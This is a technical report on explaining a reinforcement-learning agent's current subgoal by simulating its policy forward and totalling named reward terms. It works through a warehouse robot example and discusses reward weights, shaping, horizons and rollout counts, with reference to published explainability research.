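# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's current subgoal from its reward components

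## What the method does and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns from experience how to act. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Training adjusts the policy to achieve a high return, which is the reward added up over time (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

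Most algorithms use a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the discounted return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. A simulator is a program that stands in for the environment, taking a state and an action and producing the next state and the reward. Many agents learn in a simulator, so it is often still available when someone wants to know what the trained agent is doing.

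The policy itself reveals little about the agent's current subgoal, since it is usually a neural network with no readable reasons inside it. The reward is more promising, because designers often build it from several parts, called reward terms. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward function for the video game Dota 2 that adds up more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills and deaths. The agent normally receives only the sum, but the terms have names that people understand and that can describe what the agent is after. One way to use them is to run the policy forward in a simulator for a few steps, total each reward term, and call the term with the largest total the agent's current subgoal.

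### Why look several steps ahead

It is hard to infer an agent's purpose from a single action. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm whose gripper moves left while several objects lie on that side. The arm could be trying to pick up any of them. Similarly, in an example from Juozapaitis and colleagues, a racing car may swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

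Lu and colleagues addressed this by changing what counts as an action. Their robot selects whole manoeuvres, such as a grasp at a particular point, so each action already has an object. This works only for agents built that way. For an existing agent that issues small movements, the alternative is to see where those movements lead.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a subgoal. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) places it between the next action and the overall goal, as the agent's goal "for the next handful of actions", and this report uses the word in that sense. In the paper's example, a computer-controlled soldier has to protect a villager from skeletons. The overall goal is the villager's safety, the subgoal is to get over the nearest bridge, and the next action is a step north. Which of these to explain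 depends on the question. For a developer looking for a fault in a run of thousands of actions, the subgoal is often the useful one, because there are too many single steps to read an explanation of each, and the overall goal is the same at every step.

### The four steps

1. Split the reward into its named terms, so that every time step yields one number per term and the numbers add up to the reward that trained the agent.
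2. Set the simulator to the agent's present state and let the policy act for a fixed number of steps. One such run is a rollout, and the number of steps is the horizon, written $H$. If chance plays a part in the environment or the policy, repeat the run many times.
3. Total each term along each rollout and average the totals. The average estimates the term's contribution, meaning the total that the agent can expect from that term over the horizon if it goes on following its policy.
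4. Pick out the largest contribution by a stated rule, in the simplest case the highest number. The term it belongs to is the dominant term, and its name, when somebody offers it as the agent's present subgoal, is the subgoal label.

In symbols, suppose the reward has $K$ terms, $r = r_1 + \dots + r_K$. The contribution of term $k$ from state $s$ is

$$C_k(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r_k(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

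where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything that chance could bring. Under the simplest rule the dominant term is the $k$ with the highest $C_k(s)$. Because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, the $K$ contributions add up exactly to the total reward that the agent can expect over the horizon. The procedure divides that total among the names and leaves nothing over.

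In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) use the same finite sum but also fix the first action. They stop at a finite horizon because an explanation can't list infinitely many future steps. They split an action's value by time step because the value an agent learns usually sums rewards over an unlimited future, which hides when each reward is due. A reward due in three steps and one due in three hundred go into the same figure. This matters for subgoals because only the first is likely to have much to do with what the agent is doing now.

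### A robot in a warehouse

Suppose a robot is carrying a box along a warehouse aisle. The drop-off point is 12 m away, and a person is standing in the aisle 4 m ahead. Each episode (one complete run of the task) always lasts 100 steps. The reward has five terms: a bonus for each step the robot is running, a bonus for getting closer to the drop-off point, a penalty for using energy, a heavy penalty for a collision, and a bonus for delivering the box.

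Following its policy from its current position, the robot sidesteps for 4 steps, gaining no distance along the aisle, and then advances 1 m per step. The example is deterministic, so one rollout is enough. With a horizon of 10 steps and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the totals are as follows.

| Reward term | What it pays | What happens in 10 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running bonus | +1 per step | 10 steps pass | 10 |
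| Approach | +1 per metre nearer the drop-off | The robot gains 6 m | 6 |
| Energy | −0.2 per step spent moving | The robot moves on all 10 steps | −2 |
| Collision | −50 | The robot hits nobody | 0 |
| Delivery | +20 | The robot is still 6 m short | 0 |

The totals add up to 14, and the running bonus is the largest. Taken literally, the method labels the robot's subgoal "running bonus" while the robot is stepping around a person. Leaving that term out doesn't help much, because the next largest is approach, and the robot doesn't approach anything for the first 4 steps. Anyone watching would say the robot is getting out of the person's way, but the only term that concerns the person is collision, and its total is zero.

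### Where the parts come from

No single paper appears to set out all four steps under one name. The procedure combines parts that different researchers published separately, mostly to answer the narrower question of why an agent took a particular action. Saulières surveys more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, and sorts them by what they explain and how. The survey has no category for naming the current subgoal from rolled-out totals. Its closest group contains ten works that explain an agent's choice of action by the reward it can expect, and eight of the ten split the reward into types.

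The oldest part of the method comes from planning under uncertainty. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) set out to explain why a computer's recommendation was the best one available. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model behind reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a factored process, a set of variables describes each state, and the reward can be a sum of several reward variables. Khan and colleagues calculated how many times, on average, the policy would produce each value of each reward variable. If a value $r$ occurs $\lambda$ times on average, it adds $\lambda r$ to the policy's expected return, which is the sum of these products over all values and reward variables. Adding the products for one reward variable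 gives its contribution to the return over a horizon of $H$ steps.

They then sorted the entries and kept the fewest that would still prove the recommended action better than every alternative, even if each omitted entry took its worst possible value. In a model that advised university students on their courses, one or two entries were enough in all 182 starting states. In a second model, which guided people with dementia through washing their hands, explanations needed at most 6 of the 19 possible entries in each of 382 starting states.

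Khan and colleagues also showed the course explanations to 37 students, three each. Students could understand the explanation without any other information in 59 per cent of the 111 responses, and reported learning something that helped with the decision in 71 per cent. Many also wanted a comparison with the courses they would have preferred, but the explanations listed totals only for the recommended action. Khan and colleagues explained why one recommended action was optimal, and did not examine what the policy was working towards at that moment.

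The forward run first appeared in the literature on explanation in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018). They simulated a policy for $n$ steps and turned the most probable course of events into a sentence that begins "For the next n actions I will mostly perform" and goes on to give the expected situations and outcomes. In their grid world, the outcomes included reaching the goal, falling into a trap and entering a forest. The sentence describes the near future in words a user would choose, but it doesn't rank the outcomes or identify one as the one the agent is pursuing.

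Named reward types appeared as explanations in the same year, when Erwig, Fern and colleagues applied them in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* to programs that leave some choices to reinforcement learning. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues generalized the idea as reward decomposition, learning a separate value for each reward term instead of using a simulator. They described the 2009 work as not using reward decomposition. That description fits the work's basic version, which has one entry per state, but fits the factored version less well because that version has separate reward variables.

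*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that combines simulation with reward terms to explain a self-driving car's decisions. CEMA goes back to just before the action in question, simulates 100 possible continuations, and separates those in which the car takes the action from those in which it does not. The reward terms include time to the destination, sideways acceleration and collisions. CEMA calculates the difference between the two groups' averages for each term and ranks the terms by the size of that difference. In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in and slows down, and the self-driving car changes lanes. Time to the destination ranked first, so CEMA explained that changing lanes would shorten the trip. This ranking uses a contrast, the difference between a term's total under what the agent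 does and its total under a stated alternative, whereas the warehouse totals involve no alternative.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the published system closest to the whole procedure. A large language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each term separately, with a name. A simulator runs the policy forward, and a language model interprets the resulting chart for the user. The test case was a controller for four connected water tanks, with penalties for wrong water levels in the two lower tanks and for abrupt changes in the pumps. When asked what the agent was trying to achieve at a given moment, the system answered that the agent was mainly correcting the level in the second tank, and cited that tank's "dominant negative reward". Every term in this reward is a penalty, so "dominant" meant the largest loss, whereas in the warehouse it meant the largest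 gain. Kim and colleagues state no rule for choosing between the two readings; the language model chose one based on the chart.

Gyevnar and Towers use a similar idea to illustrate a proposed user test. Their hypothetical explainer would teach people an agent's subgoals by describing the expected rewards of partial sequences of states, rolled out from the current one. They did not build it.

### What has to be true for the label to be right

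A subgoal label depends on five assumptions:

- The terms add up to the reward that trained the agent, and each one stands for something a person would recognise as an aim.
- The simulator responds to the agent's actions as the real environment would, for the full length of the horizon.
- The horizon fits the subgoal, so that it is long enough for the present activity to pay off and short enough to leave out whatever comes next.
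- The term with the largest total is the one that the agent's present behaviour serves.
- The agent pursues what the reward pays for, an assumption that *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also makes when it treats the reward function as a description of the agent's overall goal.

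## Split the reward into named terms

Splitting the reward usually means editing its code. Many reward functions compute their terms separately and add them in the last line, so a programmer, or the language model that Kim and colleagues used, only has to return the terms along with the sum. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) did this for eight tasks from Gym, a widely used collection of test environments. The reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has three terms: forward progress, a penalty for using its motors and a constant bonus for staying upright.

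### Keep the weights and group the terms

Most reward functions multiply each term by a weight before adding them together. A term's contribution has to include its weight, because the agent learned from the weighted sum. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot on eleven weighted terms. One term squares the acceleration of each of the robot's 12 joints, adds the squares and multiplies the result by −0.00000025. If every joint accelerates at 100 radians per second squared, the raw value is 120,000 and the weighted value is −0.03. The term for following the commanded speed has a raw value of at most 1 and a weight of 1.5. Without the weights, the joint acceleration term would be far larger than all the others.

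*Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024) lists the weights for a six-legged robot as multiples of the simulator's time step, so a programmer who copies only the multiples gets totals on the wrong scale. Weights can change during training, and the split should use the ones in force at the end. MacGlashan and colleagues raised the weight on a two-legged walker's falling penalty from 0.01 to almost 1 during training, because starting with the full penalty tended to produce an agent that stood still. In Mousa and colleagues' robot, an operator sets the relative weights of tracking, stability and efficiency while the robot is running, so the split should use the operator's current setting.

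Logging the raw terms separately from the weights, as MacGlashan and colleagues did, is useful because you can then calculate how the existing policy would score under other weights. You can't tell from these scores what an agent retrained with those weights would do.

Eleven terms are too many for a readable label, and few people would describe a robot as trying to limit its joint acceleration. Mousa and colleagues put two terms under tracking, three under stability and three under efficiency. The remaining three, which include a penalty for using the feet unevenly, make a workable gait possible, but an operator wouldn't want to adjust them.

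There is no standard way to group reward terms. For example, *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid, and counts collisions as part of the task. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) puts collisions under style, along with jerky movements, and *Agile But Safe* (2024) puts them in a separate penalty group. If group names are used as labels, a robot swerving around a post could be labeled as pursuing task, style or penalty terms, depending on the grouping.

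### Check that the parts add up

The check needs a log of steps with the original reward for each. Apart from rounding, the weighted terms should add up to the logged reward at every step, not only on average. The log should include the last steps of episodes, since terms for crashing or landing are often zero until then.

A remainder usually means that a term is missing. If someone split Mousa and colleagues' reward into only tracking, stability and efficiency, the remainder would be exactly the three gait terms. The learning algorithm can also add a reward. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted, gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choice of actions somewhat random, and they treated this bonus as one more term. A split that matches the environment's reward can therefore omit part of the reward that trained the agent.

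The reward may also differ between stages of training. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* describes a second stage that adds penalties for moving the joints while standing. A log from the first stage would pass the check even though it lacks those penalties, so the log should come from the end of training.

The check says nothing about the names. If a programmer swaps the labels on "energy" and "collision", the sum is still correct.

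### Rewards that do not split by addition

The contributions add up to the expected reward only if the reward is a linear function of its components, a condition that Ruggeri and colleagues state formally. Each component can be any function of the state and action, so the condition is less restrictive than it sounds.

Some rewards for legged robots fail the condition. *RL + Model-based Control* (2023) trains a robot to imitate a reference motion and multiplies its reward factors together. The factors cover body height, velocity, turning rate, foot position, smoothness of action, foot slip and tilt. Each has the form

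$$r^x = \exp\left(-\left\|\frac{\hat{x}-x}{\sigma^x}\right\|^2\right)$$

where $\hat{x}-x$ is the error in quantity $x$ and $\sigma^x$ sets how much error the factor tolerates. A perfect match gives 1, and an error equal to $\sigma^x$ gives about 0.37. Suppose height and turning rate are both off by that amount and everything else is perfect. The reward is 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.14, which is 0.86 short of the maximum. Correcting the height first recovers 0.23 and correcting the turning rate then recovers 0.63. In the opposite order, the two figures change places. The loss has no unique division between the two errors.

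One option is to average over all the orders, which gives each error 0.43. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. The shares sum to the joint result, but the number of orders grows quickly with the number of factors, and the equal split comes as much from the averaging rule as from the robot.

When a reward is a product of factors, it is usually safest to keep the product as one term with a broad name, such as "imitate the reference motion", and to show the factors next to it as a diagnostic. Taking logarithms would turn the product into a sum, but the agent maximises the total reward, not the total of its logarithms. Rewards of 1 and 0.01 over two steps have a higher total than two rewards of 0.3 (1.01 against 0.6), but their logarithms have a lower total (−4.6 against −2.4).

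A reward that is otherwise a sum can also contain a product. *MoE-Loco* (2025) trains a robot to walk on two legs as well as four. It multiplies the two-legged reward for tracking velocity by a measure of body height, and sets it to zero unless the body is within about 18 degrees of upright. The sum is still easy to split, but the term's name is misleading, because a robot that rears up on its hind legs to collect this reward would get the label "tracking velocity".

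Clipping, which keeps a value within set limits, causes a similar problem when it applies to the total reward. If two terms are 3 and −5 and the code raises negative totals to zero, the agent receives 0 even though the terms add up to −2. Adding a third term of +2, named "clipping", restores the sum and records how much clipping changed the reward. If that term is often large, the other terms don't explain the reward the agent learned from well. Clipping inside a term doesn't cause this problem because the reward is still the sum of its terms. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026), for example, caps the velocity error within its velocity penalty but doesn't clip the total.

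### One reward, several splits

Many different splits pass the sum check. For Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues started with five terms, including a shaping reward added to guide learning. They then split the shaping reward into four parts, for a total of eight terms. MacGlashan and colleagues list nine for the same game because they gave each of the lander's legs its own term. All three splits add up to the same reward, but the largest term can differ between them.

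Extending the horizon from 10 steps to 16 changes the warehouse robot's totals, because the robot now reaches the drop-off point on the last step. The totals become 20 for delivery, 16 for the running bonus, 12 for approach, −3.2 for energy and 0 for collision. Delivery is the largest, which seems right.

The running bonus came out largest at 10 steps, but it can't explain why the robot does one thing and not another. The episode length is fixed, so every policy collects the same bonus, including one that drives into the person. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a similar term, which makes up much of an action's expected return but has almost the same value for every action, so removing it would hardly change what the agent does.

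This reasoning depends on the fixed episode length. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) uses a bonus for every step in which a one-legged robot has not fallen, and the episode ends when it falls. Under a similar rule in the warehouse, a robot that collided at step 4 would lose 96 points of running bonus on top of the 50-point penalty, so the bonus would be its main incentive to avoid people.

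Without the running bonus, the totals for 16 steps are 20 for delivery and 12 for approach. If the programmer had written delivery as two terms, 10 for bringing the box to the drop-off point and 10 for releasing it, approach would be the largest term, although the robot would behave the same way and earn the same reward. *Agile But Safe* uses a similar split, rewarding a four-legged robot for reaching its target position through two terms, one loose and one tight, each with a weight of 60. Someone who compares the terms one by one will underrate the target position. In general, picking the largest term favours aims that the programmer happened to write as one term.

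### Shaping terms can grow without changing the best policy

The robot's approach term guides learning. The delivery reward comes only at the end, and a robot that moves at random might never earn it. Such shaping rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes an experiment from 1998 in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The experimenters rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

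Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add the reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, where $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it. If $\gamma = 1$, every policy must also be certain to reach a final state that it can't leave and that pays nothing further, and the potential of that state must be zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any shaping reward that doesn't have this form, there is some task in which adding it makes every previously optimal policy suboptimal.

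The reason is that almost everything cancels when the shaping rewards are added up over $N$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state $s_0$ is the same whatever the agent does next, so $\Phi(s_0)$ can't favour one action over another, but the potential of the last state can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two states where an episode can end. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0, a step into the first is worth $1000\gamma$ and a step into the second is worth $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, even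 if it stops only because time has run out.

For the robot, let the potential be minus the distance to the drop-off point in metres. With $\gamma = 1$, the approach term then adds 1 point for each metre the robot moves closer and subtracts 1 for each metre it moves away. To meet Grześ's condition, the potential has to become zero at step 100, so the last step adds 1 point for each metre still left. Every policy therefore collects 12 points of approach reward over a full episode, and a robot that never moves gets all 12 at the last step. This makes the approach total as constant as the running bonus, and it varies between policies only when the horizon ends before step 100.

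If we triple the approach term, every policy collects 36 points from it over the episode instead of 12, so the best policy stays the same. But its 16-step total also rises from 12 to 36 and overtakes delivery, so the label changes from "delivery" to "approach" even if the robot makes the same movements.

When rewards are discounted, the approach total also depends on where the potential's zero point is set. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total over 16 steps is still 12. Adding 100 to the potential in every state except the one where the episode stops lowers the total to about −2.9, but again leaves the best policy unchanged.

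The theorem covers only shaping that rewards a change in potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares this with direct shaping on a humanoid robot that learns to walk. Direct shaping gives the robot a reward equal to the current potential at every step. This reward keeps accumulating while the robot stays in a good state, so a longer horizon makes the total larger. Without a discount, a potential-based reward can't total more than the rise in potential between the first state and the last.

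### Remedies and what they cost

Three adjustments address different parts of the problem: dropping constant terms, grouping a shaping term with the reward it serves, and dividing each total by its usual range. The table shows each one applied separately to the robot, with delivery as a single term. The last row assumes that approach totals in the logs range from 0 to 10 over 10 steps and from 0 to 16 over 16 steps, and that delivery totals range from 0 to 20.

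| Adjustment | Largest at 10 steps | Largest at 16 steps | Largest at 16 steps, approach tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Running bonus (10) | Delivery (20) | Approach (36) |
| Drop constants | Approach (6) | Delivery (20) | Approach (36) |
| Group approach with delivery | Running bonus (10) | Reach the drop-off (32) | Reach the drop-off (56) |
| Divide by usual range | Approach (0.6) | Delivery (1.0) | Delivery (1.0) |

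Dropping constants takes the least work. The remaining terms no longer add up to the full reward, but you can easily keep the constant in the records and only exclude it as a possible label. The risk is mistaking a term for a constant when episodes can end early. Comparing the chosen action with an alternative cancels true constants, so nobody has to identify them.

With grouping, the label doesn't change when delivery is split in two or, in this example, when the approach term is tripled. But the label is also coarser, because "reach the drop-off" no longer separates travelling from unloading. Somebody also has to decide which reward each shaping term serves, and the answer isn't always clear. For example, Lunar Lander's penalty for high speed helps the craft both to land and to avoid crashing.

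Grouping reward terms can also hide a fault. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping terms for speed and distance governed almost every decision their Lunar Lander agents made, even close to the ground, where the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. Merging the speed term with the crash penalty would have hidden this from a developer.

Dividing by the usual range cancels the tripling, since the total and its range both triple. But it also discards the designer's priorities. Energy use subtracts at most 3.2 points in 16 steps, but after division a robot that moves throughout scores −1 on energy, equal in size to the score for a completed delivery. Results also depend on which states are in the logs. If the logs contain no collisions, the collision term has no range to divide by.

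Mousa and colleagues kept their terms on the original scales and warned against reading the values as measures of importance. When they multiplied the stability and efficiency terms by 2 to 5 relative to tracking before training, the robot walked worse. The original scales are part of what the robot learned from, so any rescaling belongs in the display, not in the recorded reward.

On balance, grouping is the best default for shaping terms with a clear purpose, as long as the ungrouped totals stay available. The groups should be fixed before anyone looks at the labels, because otherwise it is too easy to pick the grouping that gives a pleasing answer. None of the three adjustments helps explain the robot's sidestep, because the collision total is zero under all of them.

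### When the reward is unknown

Sometimes an observer has no reward code to split, for example when the agent belongs to another company or is a human driver. The observer then has to propose terms and estimate their weights from the agent's behaviour, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning.

Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, split the reward into named terms for vehicles in recorded traffic. They chose five measures of a manoeuvre's outcome: lane changes, distance to the vehicle in front, a high final speed, a low final speed, and whether the vehicle experiences a force large enough to suggest a collision. A reward profile is a set of weights for these measures plus a constant.

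The method estimates a separate profile for each decision. It simulates the manoeuvres that the driver could have chosen and measures how far each outcome lies from what really happened. An outcome at distance $d$ gets a target reward of $e^{-d}$, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards zero as the outcomes diverge. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce these targets:

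$$p_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k\, m_k(\hat{o}_i) \approx e^{-d(o,\hat{o}_i)}$$

Here $o$ is the real outcome, $\hat{o}_i$ is the outcome of the $i$th simulated manoeuvre, $m_k$ is the $k$th measure, $p_k$ is its weight and $p_0$ is the constant. Multiplying each weight by its measure gives named terms, much like those from a known reward function. The targets assume that the driver wanted what happened, so someone who braked late by mistake would appear to have wanted to brake late.

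Howard and colleagues used the profiles to work out which vehicles had influenced each other. They planned a vehicle's best manoeuvre twice, once in the traffic as recorded and once in a simulation where another vehicle had acted differently. If the two plans differed enough, they concluded that the other vehicle's action had caused the first vehicle's response. They tested this on 115 scenes from highD, a set of recordings of German motorways taken from above. Each scene contained two vehicles close together in one lane, which the researchers assumed were influencing each other, and several independent vehicles.

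The method found up to 83.5 per cent of the true links. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true, was 0.768. A version of the earlier system that did not use rewards scored higher, but the new method was far more precise than the earlier version that did use them.

These scores measure whether the method links the right vehicles, but provide little evidence of whether the weights match the drivers' motives, which nobody recorded. The individual cases are more informative. For a car joining a motorway, the profile gave weight to changing lane and avoiding a collision, which is plausible. In another scene, the planned manoeuvres took a vehicle off the road, partly because none of the five measures rewarded staying in a lane. Howard and colleagues also warn that when a motive is missing from the list, the regression may give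 its weight to other measures, in which case the profile would show the wrong motive.

Adding more measures would not remove all the doubt. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies the same, and potential-based shaping is one of them. Someone watching an optimal agent in a single task therefore can't tell whether its reward includes a shaping term, or how large that term is. Observing the agent in several tasks, or adding another kind of evidence, can rule out some candidate rewards. An observer without the warehouse robot's code could not tell the original approach term from the tripled one, and those two rewards give different labels at 16 steps.

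## Run the policy forward and total each term

Once every time step yields one number per reward term, the next job is to find out what each term will add up to if the agent carries on. In a single rollout from state $s$, the total for term $k$ is

$$G_k = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r_k(s_t,a_t)$$

The term's contribution, $C_k(s)$, is the expected value of $G_k$. Where chance plays a part, the average over $n$ rollouts estimates it:

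$$\hat{C}_k(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_k^{(i)}$$

The full procedure is:

1. Copy the simulator's state at the moment in question, along with any memory that the policy or the reward code holds.
2. Write down $n$ random seeds, one for each rollout. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator.
3. For each seed, restore the copy and let the policy act for $H$ steps, with as much randomness in its actions as it has in normal use. If the episode ends early, stop there and count the remaining rewards as zero.
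4. Multiply each term's weighted value at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and add up the results, keeping one total per term.
5. Average each term's totals over the $n$ rollouts.
6. Report the spread next to each average, usually as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the totals divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

Each rollout needs a different seed, because restoring the copy may also restore the random number generator, which would make all $n$ rollouts identical. Keeping the list of seeds makes the result repeatable but no more accurate, so Gyevnar and colleagues fixed one seed for their published CEMA results and confirmed them with other seeds.

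### What to copy

Positions and velocities are often not enough to restart a simulation. The documentation for MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots and other moving bodies, lists what else affects the next step, including the internal state of simulated muscles, past control signals where there is a delay, the time, outside forces, and a starting guess carried over from the previous step to speed up calculation (MuJoCo's *Simulation*). Two copies that match on everything listed produce identical results. The starting guess has a negligible effect on the physics, but small differences grow exponentially in many systems, so two runs that differ only in this guess can soon diverge.

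Some simulators can't restore a state exactly. Genesis World stores numbers in 32 bits by default, so a reloaded state matches the original only to about 32-bit precision, although users can switch to 64 bits. A simple test is to run the original and the copy for $H$ steps with the same seed and compare the totals for each term.

The policy may have a memory too, either because its network carries information forward from earlier steps or because it takes the last few observations as input. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics* (2026), which trains a policy inside a learned model of a robot, starts each simulated run from a stretch of recorded history and actions instead of a single state. Reward code can also depend on the past. If a term penalises changes in a motor's setting, the copy needs the previous setting, or the first penalty will be wrong.

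MuJoCo automatically resets a simulation when its numbers become invalid or too large. If a rollout continues after a reset, its totals include rewards from a different situation, so it's best to flag such runs and leave them out of the average.

### How many rollouts are enough

Suppose the person in the warehouse sometimes steps sideways, and the robot has a 2 per cent chance of hitting them within the horizon. A collision costs 50 points, so the collision term's contribution is −1. The total in any one rollout is either 0 or −50, which gives a standard deviation of

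$$50\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 7$$

With 20 rollouts, the standard error is $7/\sqrt{20}$, or about 1.6, which is larger than the contribution itself.

About two times in three ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$), the 20 rollouts contain no collisions and the estimate is 0. Another 27 per cent of the time, they contain exactly one and the estimate is −2.5. No possible estimate is close to the expected value of −1. When there are no collisions, all 20 totals are the same, so the calculated standard error is zero and the estimate looks certain. But seeing no collisions in 20 rollouts is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision probability as high as 14 per cent and a contribution as low as −7. For rare events, reporting that limit is more honest than reporting a standard error of zero.

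Adding rollouts reduces the standard error slowly. Getting it down to 0.5 takes 196 rollouts, and getting it down to 0.1 takes 4,900. Labeling a state takes roughly $n \times H$ simulator steps. Terms that contribute a small amount at every step usually need far fewer rollouts than a rare penalty.

The label depends on the gap between the top two terms, so the error in that gap matters more than the error in either total. The best way to estimate that error is to subtract one term from the other within each rollout and take the standard error of the differences. Calculating a separate standard error for each total misses the fact that totals often rise and fall together, as when a robot has to wait for someone and loses both approach and delivery points.

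Gyevnar and colleagues tested how CEMA's explanations depend on the number of simulations. They drew 50 samples of simulations at each of several sizes from 5 to 100, and CEMA identified the right causes even from the small samples. The plotted results cover which actions of other vehicles caused the car's decision but not which reward terms did, so they don't show how many rollouts it takes to estimate a rare penalty.

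Van der Waa and colleagues built the most probable course of events by taking the most likely transition at each step. This takes less computation than averaging over many rollouts, but it leaves out anything unlikely. The robot's 2 per cent chance of a collision would never appear, and the collision total would be 0. The whole sequence may also be improbable. If the most likely transition has an 80 per cent chance at each of 10 steps, the sequence happens only 11 per cent of the time. An average over many rollouts therefore gives better totals.

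Van der Waa and colleagues also simulate alternatives a user asks about, such as going right and then up instead of up and then right. They add a bonus to the agent's learned values for the actions the user named, then let the agent choose as usual. They multiply the bonus by $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the present state and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the bonus fades. They recommend simulating at least $3\sigma$ steps, by which point the agent is almost back to its own policy. The explanation can then list the outcomes that occur under only one of the two policies.

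In a pilot study, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations from a grid world. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's policy to explanations of its next action. The task was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may account for the preference.

### How far to look ahead

For the original warehouse robot, delivery is the largest term over 16 steps but totals 0 over 15, even though the robot behaves identically in both cases.

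A sweep tests every horizon to show where the label changes. One long rollout contains all the shorter ones, so the sweep needs no extra simulation, only a record of the running totals after each step. The results for the robot, with $\gamma = 1$, are as follows.

| Horizon in steps | Largest of all five terms | Largest without the running bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Running bonus | Approach, collision and delivery tie at 0 |
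| 5–15 | Running bonus | Approach |
| 16–19 | Delivery | Delivery |
| 20 | Delivery and running bonus tie | Delivery |
| 21–100 | Running bonus | Delivery |

With all five terms, delivery is the sole leader at only 4 of the 100 possible horizons. Without the constant running bonus, the sweep is easier to interpret as the robot approaching the drop-off point and then delivering the box. The first four steps, when the robot is stepping around the person, have no clear label.

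If the label changes with the horizon, reporting both labels and the horizon at which they change is more useful than reporting only one label. The choice of horizon hardly matters when the label stays the same from 8 steps to 30, but the reader needs to know if it changes between 15 and 16. The simulation can also run until an event, such as the end of a manoeuvre, instead of for a fixed number of steps. CEMA's simulations, for example, continue until the car reaches its destination. That suits a question about why the car changed lanes, but when the question is about the current subgoal, it can add rewards from later activities to the total.

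Discounting also changes the label. At 16 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, the delivery reward is worth $20 \times 0.9^{15}$, or about 4.1 points. If the approach term gives a flat one point per metre, its discounted total is about 4.7, which exceeds the delivery total. In the potential-based form, the approach total would be 12. With the flat reward, the label changes at a discount factor of about 0.92.

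For a claim about what the agent is pursuing, the discount factor used in training is the better default, because it reflects how much weight the agent has learned to give each future reward. With $\gamma = 1$, the totals show what will happen over the horizon, regardless of that weight.

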